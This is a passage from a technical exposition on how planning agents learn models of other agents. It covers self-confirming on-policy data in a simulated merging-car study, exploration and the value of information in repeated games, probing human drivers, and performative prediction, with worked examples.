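| Neural network | Off-policy | No improvement; did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural network | On-policy | No improvement; kept letting the driver pass |
| Neural network | Idealised | Matched the theory-of-mind model with about ten times as much data |
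| PPO | Trial and error | Lower reward, despite several orders of magnitude more data |

The off-policy recordings did show some influence on the driver, who reacted mildly to the passing car. The theory-of-mind model could extrapolate from this mild reaction to the stronger one a merge provokes, but the network could not.

The paper is inconsistent about how fully the idealised data solved the problem. According to the text, the network matched the theory-of-mind model's performance, but according to a figure caption, the theory-of-mind model earned the most and the network still waited, on average, for the driver to pass. The safest reading is that the idealised data helped a lot, while the other data didn't help at all.

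The PPO result is less informative about the effect of data because PPO, unlike the model-based learners, had no model of how cars move and could not plan ahead. The simulated driver also reacts to the ego car's future plan, which PPO doesn't produce, so Swamy and colleagues had to invent a plan for the driver to react to.

### How on-policy data got stuck

Here, on-policy data only reinforced the initial mistake, although they are the usual remedy for a mismatch between training and use. After training on a lone driver, the network predicted that the driver would pass, so the planner made the car wait, and the driver did pass. The new recordings matched the prediction, so refitting did not correct the network, and the planner chose to wait again.

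The data were *self-confirming* because the car never tried the merge, where the model's predictions were wrong. A closed-loop test of prediction accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the predictions were accurate on the histories that the policy produced.

On-policy data correct a model that overestimates how often drivers yield, after some bad merges, but can leave an overly cautious model uncorrected indefinitely. In the earlier example, a merge saves ten seconds if the driver yields and loses twenty otherwise. If drivers yield 90% of the time, merging saves seven seconds on average. But a model that puts the chance at 50% predicts an average loss of five seconds, so the car waits, and the estimate stays at 50% however many rounds of on-policy data the engineer collects. If instead the model predicts 90% and the true rate is 50%, the car merges, about ten of the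 first twenty drivers refuse to yield, and the next refit corrects the estimate.

The idealised data broke the loop because they contained merges. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, these data served as exploration data from a near-optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues found that idealised data worked less well alone than when mixed with on-policy data. This fits the split of the loss above, since a network trained only on good merges can still overrate bad ones.

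It also makes sense that the network needed more data than the theory-of-mind model, which had to estimate only a handful of weights because its designers had supplied the driver's planning process. The network had more than 32,000 parameters and had to learn from examples how a driver's response depends on distance, speed and the ego car's path.

Nobody could collect the idealised data in practice, because that requires knowing the driver's behaviour in advance. Swamy and colleagues suggest two realistic substitutes. One is better exploration, which requires more data and leads to some bad drives. The other is recordings of people merging in front of other people, which are suitable if the robot's best plan resembles what people do. Those recordings would contain the missing merges, but they could also bring back the confounding problem of the selective safety driver.

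### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

Because the original simulated driver matched the theory-of-mind model's assumptions exactly, Swamy and colleagues also built eight other drivers. They trained new models for these drivers and tested how well models trained on the original driver performed on the other eight. The last column of the table gives the result of this transfer test.

| Driver | What changed | Models trained on the original driver |
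|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans only one step ahead | Theory of mind did better |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Theory of mind did better |
| Panicking | Has the same limits and stops if a car is close behind | Theory of mind did better |
| Obstructed view | Doesn't see cars in blind spots | Theory of mind did better |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the ego car | Theory of mind did better |
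| Blind-spot-protective | Avoids having cars in blind spots | Both did about as well as before |
| Lane prediction | Leaves a lane if the ego car angles towards it | Both did about as well as before |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars in the same lane more than cars alongside | Not discussed separately |

When Swamy and colleagues trained new models for each driver, they gave the network idealised data where they could. The theory-of-mind model still did better with little data in every case they reported. With more data, the network usually matched it but never did better, which is surprising because the theory-of-mind model's assumptions were now wrong and the network's data was excellent.

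With the aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind model helped because its error happened to offset the planner's short-sightedness, not because its predictions were better. The model wrongly expected the driver to slow down a lot, which made merging in front look worthwhile over the few steps the planner considered. Against the real driver, merging in front wasn't worthwhile over those few steps, but it was over the whole drive. With accurate predictions, the same planner chose a worse plan. Some of the transfer results have a similar explanation. The myopic, panicking and bounded-control drivers were slower, so a car that always expected to get in front usually could.

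A planner that looked further ahead might therefore erase or reverse the theory-of-mind model's advantage. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with the right data would usually do better in the end. No real people took part, and a merge that relies on an aggressive driver slowing down could end in a collision with a real driver.

The choice of task matters too. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached a driver from behind and tried to get them to change lanes. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan in that task, so Swamy and colleagues designed the merging task so that the robot's influence on the driver would matter. The study shows that on-policy collection can fail completely, but not how often it does. It also doesn't show that a theory-of-mind model always avoids this failure. If the initial recordings had contained no evidence that drivers avoid other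 cars, that model could have failed in the same way.

### Random play before training

A simple way to avoid the trap is to act at random for a while before training begins. *The Reciprocity Gradient* tested this in a reputation game with three agents. In each interaction, a donor decides how much to give, and the recipient receives ten times that amount and then publishes a rating of the donor. In the hardest version for action learning, the other agents follow a strict rule that rates donors by both the gift and the recipient's reputation. The learner does best by giving only to recipients with good reputations.

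Most interactions in the on-policy data were cooperative, so the learner's models of the other two agents had few examples of how those agents treat others with poor reputations. To remedy this, the learner first gave random amounts for 100 episodes. It then fitted its models to these episodes and froze them for the rest of training.

| Training | Runs that learned to discriminate | Average payoff over all runs |
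|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the other agents' rules | 5 of 5 | 3.25 |
| On-policy data | 1 of 3 | 2.56 |
| On-policy data with some noise in the learner's actions | 0 of 3 | 2.71 |
| Random phase, frozen models, more noise and longer training | 7 of 10 | 2.81 |

The paper reports that the full remedy reached 94% of the payoff achieved with direct access, but this counts only the seven successful runs. Over all ten, the figure is 87%. The improvement over on-policy data is also uncertain. Seven of ten runs succeeded with the remedy and one of three with on-policy data, and if the remedy had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance 31% of the time. Because the remedy combines four changes, the experiment can't show how much the random phase contributed. It suggests that adding a little noise around the current policy is a poor substitute for data from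 elsewhere, though this too is based on only three runs.

The models fitted to random play were very accurate on an even grid of situations, with errors of at most 0.012, yet they overestimated the learner's payoff by about 1.0 per interaction throughout training. In other configurations, where the learner kept refitting its models to on-policy data, the overestimate was only 0.1 to 0.3. This is consistent with exploration supplying coverage and on-policy data correcting overestimates of the current policy, though the configurations differed in other ways. The planner's preference for overrated plans can't fully explain the gap of 1.0, which was there before the policy had changed. The paper suggests that tiny errors built up over about 50 interactions per episode.

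Varying the starting situation can also make the data more diverse. In a version where the learner chose only its ratings, it earned an average of 0.43 when every agent began with the same middling reputation and 0.82 when starting reputations varied. Its ratings distinguished generous from selfish donors only in the second case. Each average covers five runs, and varying the starting reputations also changes the game, so better data may not explain the whole difference.

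*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) combined exploration with on-policy data in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The program first learned to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, except that it made a random legal move 15% of the time to see replies to unusual play. It then switched to its own policy and learned to exploit the opponents, while still training its predictions on the new hands.

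Against twelve opponents it had not met in training, the program won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same cards. Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which the program did 0.821 better per hand. It did 0.171 worse per hand than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent that called slightly too often.

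Caen and colleagues did not vary the 15% share of random moves, but they trained a version that had no separate phases and aimed only to exploit its opponents. Its average gain was almost the same, at 0.102, but it did worse against an equilibrium player, at −0.101 instead of −0.050. Continued learning on the program's own hands seems to matter more. Giving prediction less weight in the exploitation phase lowered the average gain to 0.061 and the result against an equilibrium player to −0.283. However, the predictions and the policy share most of one network, so this change may have harmed the policy directly.

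Unlike the merging car, this program also learned from exact best responses to its training opponents' real strategies, which a separate program computed. A wrong prediction therefore couldn't keep it on a bad policy by preventing it from seeing the alternatives.

### When each source is enough

Old logs are enough when the other agent's behaviour is stable and the new policy stays close to what the logs contain. They can also support a policy that departs further from the logs if the model has the right structure for extrapolating. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* formalises this for games where a known set of features determines rewards and how the situation changes. A learner can then act well in situations missing from the recordings, provided that their features resemble those of recorded situations. The features must also be detailed enough to distinguish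 situations that call for different actions. If every situation had the same features, any recording would formally cover all of them, but the learner couldn't tell them apart. The paper's method for learners who can question an expert during play clearly beat behaviour cloning at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, so recorded data still fell short in quite simple games.

Recordings of people are most useful when the robot's best plan is something people already do and the model receives the cues those people used. They provide good data on ordinary merges but little useful data on manoeuvres that only a robot would attempt.

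On-policy data alone can be enough if the initial policy already tries roughly the right things, or if the model starts out optimistic about the alternatives. In other versions of the reputation game, the learner reached more than 90% of the reference payoff without the random phase, because always cooperating was close to the best policy and the learner found it unaided. A merging car that starts out expecting to be let in will also gather the data it needs, but it may have to cope with some refusals first.

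Random exploration works when mistakes do little harm and a few lucky actions are enough to reach the informative situations. If a merge takes seven correct choices in a row with two options each, a random policy completes it about once in 128 attempts. With fourteen choices, it needs more than 16,000 attempts on average. The ego agent then has to choose its exploratory actions deliberately or start from demonstrations that already reach the informative situations.

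None of these sources is safe on its own for a planner that will keep changing its policy. Ross and Bagnell's even split between exploration and current-policy data is a reasonable starting point, particularly for a model too simple to fit all the data. The exploration half should include plans that the planner rejects under the current model but that a good policy might use. The engineer should keep adding such data in later rounds so that on-policy data don't greatly outnumber them.

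## Choosing actions to learn about the other agent

Random actions can fill gaps in an agent model, but the ego agent can often work out which action would be most informative. Deciding whether to take that action is a planning problem. A test merge in traffic, for example, loses or saves time immediately, and the other driver's response improves the model for later merges. The merge may also change how that driver behaves afterwards, for instance if the driver is annoyed and closes every gap for the next mile. A robot mapping an empty building doesn't have this problem, because exploring the building doesn't change it.

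All three effects fit into one equation. Suppose the ego agent has candidate models $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ of the other agent and gives model $k$ the probability $\beta_k$. Let $r(a,b)$ be the payoff in one round of a repeated game, and $\gamma$ the weight on each round's payoff relative to the round before. The most the ego agent can expect to earn from history $h$ onwards is

$$V(h,\beta) = \max_a \sum_b \Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\sigma_k(b \mid h)\Big)\big[r(a,b) + \gamma\,V(h',\beta')\big],$$

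where $h'$ is the history with the new actions added and $\beta'$ is the set of probabilities after an update by Bayes' rule. The immediate payoff is $r(a,b)$. Information enters through $\beta'$, and influence on the other agent enters through $h'$, since each candidate model may respond differently to the new history. An agent that could solve this equation would need no separate rule for when to explore.

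### Planning against several possible opponents

Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, combined a learned model of the opponent with a strategy for exploring its behaviour. They tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which the experts described earlier cooperated until somebody cheated, or *defected*. The model-based learner did better than both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and exploration significantly improved its results.

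Albrecht and Stone describe related work from the same period by Carmel and Markovitch, who represented an opponent as a finite automaton, a small machine with a few internal states, an action for each state and rules for moving between states. The learner looks for the smallest automaton that fits the opponent's past actions, and adds states when a new action contradicts the current automaton.

Preferring small automata can lead to harmful mistakes. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the smallest automaton that fits the record has one state and always cooperates. Modeling an opponent who would retaliate forever after a single defection takes two states, but the second state isn't needed to explain any recorded action. A learner that keeps only the smallest model will therefore predict that it can defect without retaliation.

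Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several models that fit the opponent's past behaviour. Their agent looks ahead and values each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this lookahead did better than the other exploration methods they tried.

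Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, though. With two actions on each side, a round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about a million possible sequences. Albrecht and Stone conclude that this exponential growth makes such methods intractable in complex settings.

### An opponent who never forgives

A small example shows the tradeoffs involved in lookahead. As in the earlier game, each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The opponent has cooperated so far. With probability $q$ it always cooperates, and otherwise it plays "grim trigger", which means it cooperates until the ego agent defects once and then defects forever.

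If the ego agent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 per round against either type, which is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. If it defects, it earns 5 in that round. Against the unconditional cooperator it can go on earning 5, for a total of 50. Against the unforgiving opponent it can then earn only 1 per round by defecting too, for a total of $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. The expected value of defecting is

$$50q + 14(1-q) = 14 + 36q,$$

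which exceeds 30 only if $q$ is greater than $4/9$. An agent that cares more about the future needs a slightly higher $q$, but the threshold never rises above one half.

Cooperating for a few more rounds before deciding doesn't help, because both types respond to cooperation in the same way and so $q$ doesn't change. If $q$ is above $4/9$, waiting only delays the gain from defecting. If it is below, defection still won't be worthwhile after the extra rounds.

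Defecting reveals the opponent's type, but too late to be useful in this game. Once the ego agent has defected, its best reply to both types is to defect again, so learning the type doesn't change what it does. If the agent knew the type beforehand, it could earn 50 from the cooperator and 30 from the unforgiving opponent, an average of $30 + 20q$. At $q = 4/9$, that is about 8.9 more than it can get without knowing.

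Now suppose that the ego agent explores at random. In each round until its first defection, it defects with probability 0.05 and otherwise cooperates. After that, it always defects.

| Plan | Value against the unconditional cooperator | Value against the unforgiving opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Defect from now on | 50 | 14 |
| Cooperate, with a 5% chance of defecting each round until the first defection | 36.9 | 24.5 |

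The random plan is never better than both of the others, whatever the value of $q$. If the opponent is unforgiving, exploration is bound to end cooperation eventually, and the chance that cooperation lasts even 20 rounds is only 36%. The damage is permanent, so lowering the exploration rate over time, as many learning algorithms do, cannot restore cooperation lost early on. Albrecht and Stone point out that exploring through occasional random actions does not account for this risk of influencing the other agent in unintended ways. They also note that Carmel and Markovitch recognised the importance of safe exploration in the 1990s, but that it had received little attention by 2017.

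### What information is worth

Full lookahead usually requires too much computation, so practical methods estimate the benefit of exploring in simpler ways. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre) does this for a single learner using the *value of information*, the amount by which an agent expects new information to improve its later decisions. By this measure, even surprising information has no value if it could not change any decision.

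Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to settings with other agents. Their learner holds beliefs about the game, including its payoffs, and about the other agents' strategies, and updates both after every action. They tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead, accounting for how each possible outcome would change the learner's beliefs but assuming they stay fixed after that. The other estimates what the learner would gain from knowing an action's long-run value exactly.

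For this second method, let $\bar Q(a)$ be the long-run payoff the learner currently expects from action $a$, with $a_1$ the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up. The gain from learning that the true value of $a$ is $x$ is

$$\text{gain}_a(x) = \begin{cases} \bar Q(a_2) - x & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } x < \bar Q(a_2),\\ x - \bar Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } x > \bar Q(a_1),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

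The gain is positive only if the learner would switch to a different action. To estimate it, the learner samples several possible games from its beliefs, solves each one and averages the gains. It adds this average to $\bar Q(a)$ and takes the action with the highest total.

The same reasoning can stop the overcautious merging car from collecting only data that confirm its model. As before, a merge saves ten seconds if the driver yields and loses twenty otherwise. Suppose the car gives equal probability to two models, one in which 90% of drivers yield and one in which 10% do. Merging saves seven seconds on average under the first model and loses 17 under the second. The expected loss is five seconds, so a planner that ignores the value of information makes the car wait.

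Learning that the 90% model is right would save seven seconds on each later merge, while learning that the 10% model is right would leave the car waiting as before. Perfect information would therefore save an average of 3.5 seconds per later opportunity. A single test merge would save less because one driver's response isn't conclusive. If the driver yields, the probability of the 90% model rises to 0.9, and merging is then expected to save 4.6 seconds. The driver yields half the time, so the test saves an average of 2.3 seconds per later opportunity. The test itself loses five seconds on average, so it takes three later opportunities to make up the lost time.

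The calculation depends on how the car represents its uncertainty. A model that assumes a fixed 50% chance of yielding for every driver also predicts 50%, but it gives the car no reason to try a merge, because the driver's response wouldn't change the estimate. An ordinary network that outputs only the 50% doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested their methods in games where both players receive the same payoff. In the *penalty game*, each player picks one of three actions. Both receive 10 if they both pick the first or both pick the third, and 2 if they both pick the second. If one picks the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty, and any other combination gives 0. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier added random noise to the payoffs and ran each pair of learners 30 times.

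With a penalty of 20 and a discount of 0.95, three methods designed to find the best outcome did so in almost every run. They explore optimistically, assuming that the partner will eventually choose the action this outcome requires. But they incurred so many penalties that both value-of-information methods earned more in total. The perfect-information method reached a payoff of 10 in 25 runs. The one-step method did so in 14 runs and settled for 2 in the other 16. With a penalty of 100 and better prior knowledge of the payoffs, both value-of-information methods settled for 2 in most runs and still earned far more than the methods that kept trying for 10.

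The advantage wasn't universal. With a discount of 0.75, WoLF-PHC, a learner that doesn't model its partner, earned more than the perfect-information method. That method assumes that trying an action once reveals its true value, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge is far from the case.

In another game, the players had to coordinate at each of five stages to earn 10, but could take 2 and start again at any point. The perfect-information method found the best policy in 7 of 30 runs with a discount of 0.99 and in 3 with a discount of 0.75. The lower discount gives the learner less reason to give up immediate reward for what it may learn. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last stage.

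These experiments don't test the most distinctive part of the theory, which is how it accounts for an action's effect on the other agent's later behaviour. For simplicity, the learners assumed that their partner picks actions with fixed frequencies in each situation, as in fictitious play, so they couldn't represent an unforgiving opponent. After a long period of mutual cooperation, such a learner would believe that the opponent nearly always cooperates, value defection at close to 50, and defect, even if $q$ were tiny. The partners also had the same interests as the learner, so they had no reason to retaliate.

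### Opponents who forget, and fresh starts

No learner can do as well as possible against both the unconditional cooperator and the unforgiving opponent in a single game. Telling them apart requires a defection, which ends any chance of lasting cooperation with the unforgiving opponent. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) makes this point with slightly different payoffs. It also discusses two conditions that make exploration safer, which are that the opponent forgets or that the learner can start again.

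An opponent has *bounded memory* if its next action depends only on the last $k$ rounds. The agent can then treat those rounds as the state in an ordinary single-agent planning problem, where the opponent's policy determines how the state changes after each of the agent's actions. If each player has two actions, there are $4^k$ states, or 64 for a memory of three rounds.

Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, LoE-AIM, learns the opponent's policy as it plays. Where it hasn't yet seen the opponent's response to a history, it assumes the response that would suit the learner best, which leads it to try unfamiliar histories. If the opponent is deterministic, one visit to each history is enough. A version for opponents who randomise estimates the frequency of each response instead. The algorithm either keeps discovering new responses or settles on the best reply to what it has learned. If every history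 can be reached from every other, it ends up with the best reply to the opponent's actual policy. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* introduced their later algorithm, CMLeS, which guarantees near-optimal play against such opponents with high probability.

Suppose the unforgiving opponent is replaced by one that remembers and punishes a defection for only three rounds. The ego agent defects once and earns 5, cooperates through three rounds of punishment for 0, and then returns to 3 per round. With the payoffs and discount used above, the total is 24.7, which is 5.3 less than uninterrupted cooperation. The same defection reduced the total by 16 against the opponent that never forgives. The information is also useful now, because the agent should go back to cooperating if the opponent punishes and keep defecting if it doesn't. The test raises the expected total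 if $q$ is above about 0.23, compared with 0.44 before.

LoE-AIM doesn't make this comparison. Its assumption about unseen responses amounts to setting $q$ to 1, so it will defect against an unforgiving opponent too. Optimism is reasonable if the effects of mistakes are temporary, but it can lead to large losses if they last.

A learner can also recover if it meets a series of opponents who use the same strategy and know nothing about its earlier games. In Chakraborty and Stone's example, an auctioneer sells one item after another to a pool of bidders. Nobody can take back a bid, but each new item starts a new auction. Chakraborty and Stone extended LoE-AIM to store its models of past opponents, match each new opponent to a stored model and continue learning from that model.

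Fresh starts turn the defection from a gamble into a useful experiment. Suppose the ego agent will play $N$ separate games, all against the same type. If it defects in the first game, it earns $14 + 36q$ there and then knows how to play the others, which are worth $30 + 20q$ each on average. This beats cooperating throughout if

$$q > \frac{16}{16 + 20N}.$$

The threshold is $4/9$ for one game, about 0.29 for two and about 0.07 for ten. If the games have a known last round, the agent can lose even less payoff by defecting in the second-to-last round, since one round remains to see the response and little cooperation is left to lose.

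However, the new opponents must be truly new, which excludes drivers who have already met other cars running the same software. If opponents vary, testing one also reveals only a little about the next.

### Probing human drivers

In driving, the uncertainty is often about a trait of one particular driver, and a small movement can reveal that trait. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* gives the example of a car that edges towards the next lane to find out how assertive the driver there is.

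In the earlier merging example, half of the drivers are attentive and yield with probability 0.9, and the rest yield with probability 0.2. Merging in front of everyone loses 3.5 seconds on average, so a car that can't tell them apart should wait. Suppose the car first drifts towards the lane marking, and 60% of attentive drivers slow down in response but only 5% of inattentive ones do. If the driver slows down, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.92, and merging saves 5.4 seconds on average. If the driver doesn't slow down, that probability falls to 0.30 and the car should wait. About a third of drivers slow down, so drifting first gains an average of 1.75 seconds per encounter, not counting any downsides of the drift itself. That is half of what the car would gain from knowing for certain which drivers were attentive.

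Sadigh and colleagues (2016) developed information-gathering actions of this kind for autonomous cars. As Albrecht and Stone describe the method, it repeatedly plans a short way ahead and trades off a given reward against the reduction of uncertainty about the person's type. One way to write such an objective is

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[R(a)] + \lambda\big(H(\beta) - \mathbb{E}[H(\beta')]\big),$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward, $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and the designer chooses $\lambda$, the price of a bit. This is much easier to compute than the long-run value of information, but it can reward useless knowledge. In the game with the unforgiving opponent, at $q = 0.3$, defecting costs 5.2 on average and resolves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. An agent that values a bit at 6 would defect, although the information can't improve any later choice.

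*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also uses a heuristic objective for probing. In simulated driving, its car interacted with a human agent to uncover that agent's preferences and internal model, which gave better results than a baseline that learned only by watching. The simulated human's way of responding stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people learn from being probed.

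*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) provides a way to measure the most that probing could add. In simulated motorway driving, it compares a planner that knew every driver's hidden traits with one that assumed all drivers were alike. The difference in their performance is the most that any method of learning the traits could gain. Planners that inferred the traits and allowed for the remaining uncertainty came close to this limit, especially when the traits were correlated with something the car could measure. In such cases, ordinary observation may reveal enough that deliberate probing would add little.

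Active information gathering is still far from routine in driving systems. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction* (2025) calls it a promising complement to passive observation, and *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) studies its use with groups.

Unlike a poker program, a person bears some of the risk of being probed and has not agreed to the test. The gain of 1.75 seconds includes only the car's time. If each nudge delayed the surrounding drivers by two seconds in total, traffic as a whole would lose time. A planner whose reward leaves out the delay and risk to other people will therefore probe too much.

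Safety also limits which probes are acceptable. A test for inattention is informative because inattentive drivers tend not to react, so the probe must be safe even if the driver does nothing. Drifting within the car's own lane is safe in that case if there is enough space, but moving into the gap is not. An engineer can add a hard constraint that restricts the planner to probes that are safe under every plausible model of the driver, including those it assigns a low probability. Without this constraint, a large enough $\lambda$ could outweigh a small probability of a crash.

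Even a safe probe can have unwanted effects that nobody knows in advance. Albrecht and Stone contrast this with ordinary experimental design, which usually assumes that the experimenter knows each experiment's cost and possible outcomes. A nudge may startle a driver into braking in front of somebody else. If many cars nudge without merging, drivers may learn to ignore them, which makes later nudges less informative and real merges more dangerous.

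## Agents that adapt to the policy they face

Historical data once suggested that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. A government that tried to use this to get permanently lower unemployment could fail, because firms would come to expect the higher inflation and change their hiring decisions. The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people choose their decision rules partly in response to the policy they face, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, although Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had discussed the idea decades earlier.

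An agent model fitted to old recordings has the same weakness, because it estimates $\sigma_{\pi_0}$, the other agent's behaviour towards the old policy, while the planner needs $\sigma_{\pi_1}$, the behaviour towards the new one. The critique suggests modelling the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, because these should change less than the decisions do. Theory-of-mind models also take this approach.

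For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. A model fitted only to this history would predict no robberies with or without guards, and a planner using it would dismiss the guards to save money. A model of robbers who want gold but don't want to get caught predicts that robberies would start once the guards left. This prediction depends on assumptions about the robbers' goals, and in other settings people's goals can change too.

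### Predictions that change their own target

A bank that predicts a high risk of default on a loan will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome being predicted.

The central idea is the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. For a planning agent, the parameters determine the policy and the policy influences the other agent, so the map combines both steps. Engineers usually respond to the resulting shift by retraining. They collect data under the current model $\theta_k$ and fit the next one:

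$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model's loss is measured on the data that model would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

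Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\mu$ sets the bias the coin would have without the forecast's influence and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of that influence. With squared error as the loss, each round of retraining fits the forecast to the coin's probabilities under the previous model, so $\theta_{k+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_k$. If $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\theta$ starts at 0, its next values are 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124. They approach the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.125$. When $x = 1$, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 62.5%, which is also the true probability.

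The expected squared error after deployment is $\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.167. This optimal model forecasts 66.7% when the true probability is 63.3%. Its error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 versus 0.2344), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

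Retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues assume that changing the parameters by a distance $\Delta$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, and they call $\varepsilon$ the *sensitivity*. The distance between two distributions is how far probability has to travel, on average, to turn one into the other. They also assume that the loss is $\beta$-*smooth* in the data, so that moving a data point changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and $\gamma$-*strongly convex*, so that its curvature in the parameters is at least $\gamma$. Changing the deployed model's parameters by $\Delta$ then changes the average gradient by at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta$, and the best-fitting parameters by at most $\varepsilon\beta\Delta/\gamma$.

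If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the coin, that factor is 0.2. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

### Accurate models that lead to poor plans

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. An engineer can check for stability by collecting new data and refitting. Checking for optimality is harder, since those data don't show how people would respond to another model.

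The merging car can get stuck with an accurate model in this way. Suppose that, once people in the area know the car, 80% of drivers yield if it always merges steadily, but only 35% yield if it merges hesitantly, braking at the first sign of resistance. The planner merges steadily if the predicted yield rate is above two thirds and hesitantly otherwise. If the model predicts 80%, the car merges steadily and 80% of drivers yield, while if it predicts 35%, the car merges hesitantly and 35% yield. Retraining doesn't change the prediction in either case, because it exactly matches how drivers respond to the car.

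With the same gains and losses as before, merging steadily saves four seconds on average. Merging hesitantly saves a quarter of a second if a failed merge loses only five seconds instead of twenty. Unlike the log of the car that always waited, the hesitant car's log contains plenty of merges, but it has no evidence of how drivers would treat a car with a different reputation.

The performatively optimal model may not lead to the best plan either, because its loss measures prediction error rather than reward. For example, if other drivers never let a car merge, its model could predict their behaviour perfectly while the car remains stuck in its lane.

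### Stability when the influence is strong

In the hesitant car's case, a small change in the prediction near two thirds causes a sudden change in behaviour, so the sensitivity condition fails. This is common when people or machines act on whether a prediction passes a threshold, and there may then be no stable model.

An example in Farina and Perdomo (2026), *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, works like a traffic forecast. A service forecasts congestion on a road as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is above one half, drivers avoid the road and congestion is 0. Otherwise they all take it and congestion is 1. A service that refits its forecast to only the latest day alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it refits to all the days so far, its forecasts approach one half: 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and so on.

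Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. An algorithm's *external regret* is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model on the same data. If regret per round falls to zero, a random choice among the models deployed so far is stable on average, meaning no single model would have had a lower loss on the data those models produced. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, and it covers common methods such as gradient descent when the loss is convex.

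A stable forecast can still be of little use. The forecast is always about one half, and the road is jammed on half the days. Someone who knew how drivers respond could predict each day's traffic exactly, or keep the road clear by announcing a slightly higher number. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case, stable solutions have the highest possible loss after deployment.

The theorem also extends to data that depend on every model deployed so far. In this form, it applies to repeated interaction with one person who learns and remembers. However, it compares models only on the interactions that took place, not on what the person would have done under another policy. Its convex examples also don't cover most neural networks.

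Deploying a new model may be much harder than collecting data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a large platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space, then calculates how often to use each model it tried. For a convex loss with $d$ parameters, the resulting mixture of models is within $\eta$ of stability after about $d\log(1/\eta)$ deployments, ignoring smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required.

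With ten parameters and $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 70 deployments, compared with roughly a million for gradient descent under the earlier guarantee for convex losses. But the neural network in the merging study had more than 32,000 parameters, so it would need over 200,000 deployments by the same formula, even if its loss were convex. The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. A driver who is still getting used to a car breaks this assumption, and Farina and Perdomo leave responses that depend on history to future work. The method is better suited to a large population that settles quickly after each deployment.

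### What retraining selects for

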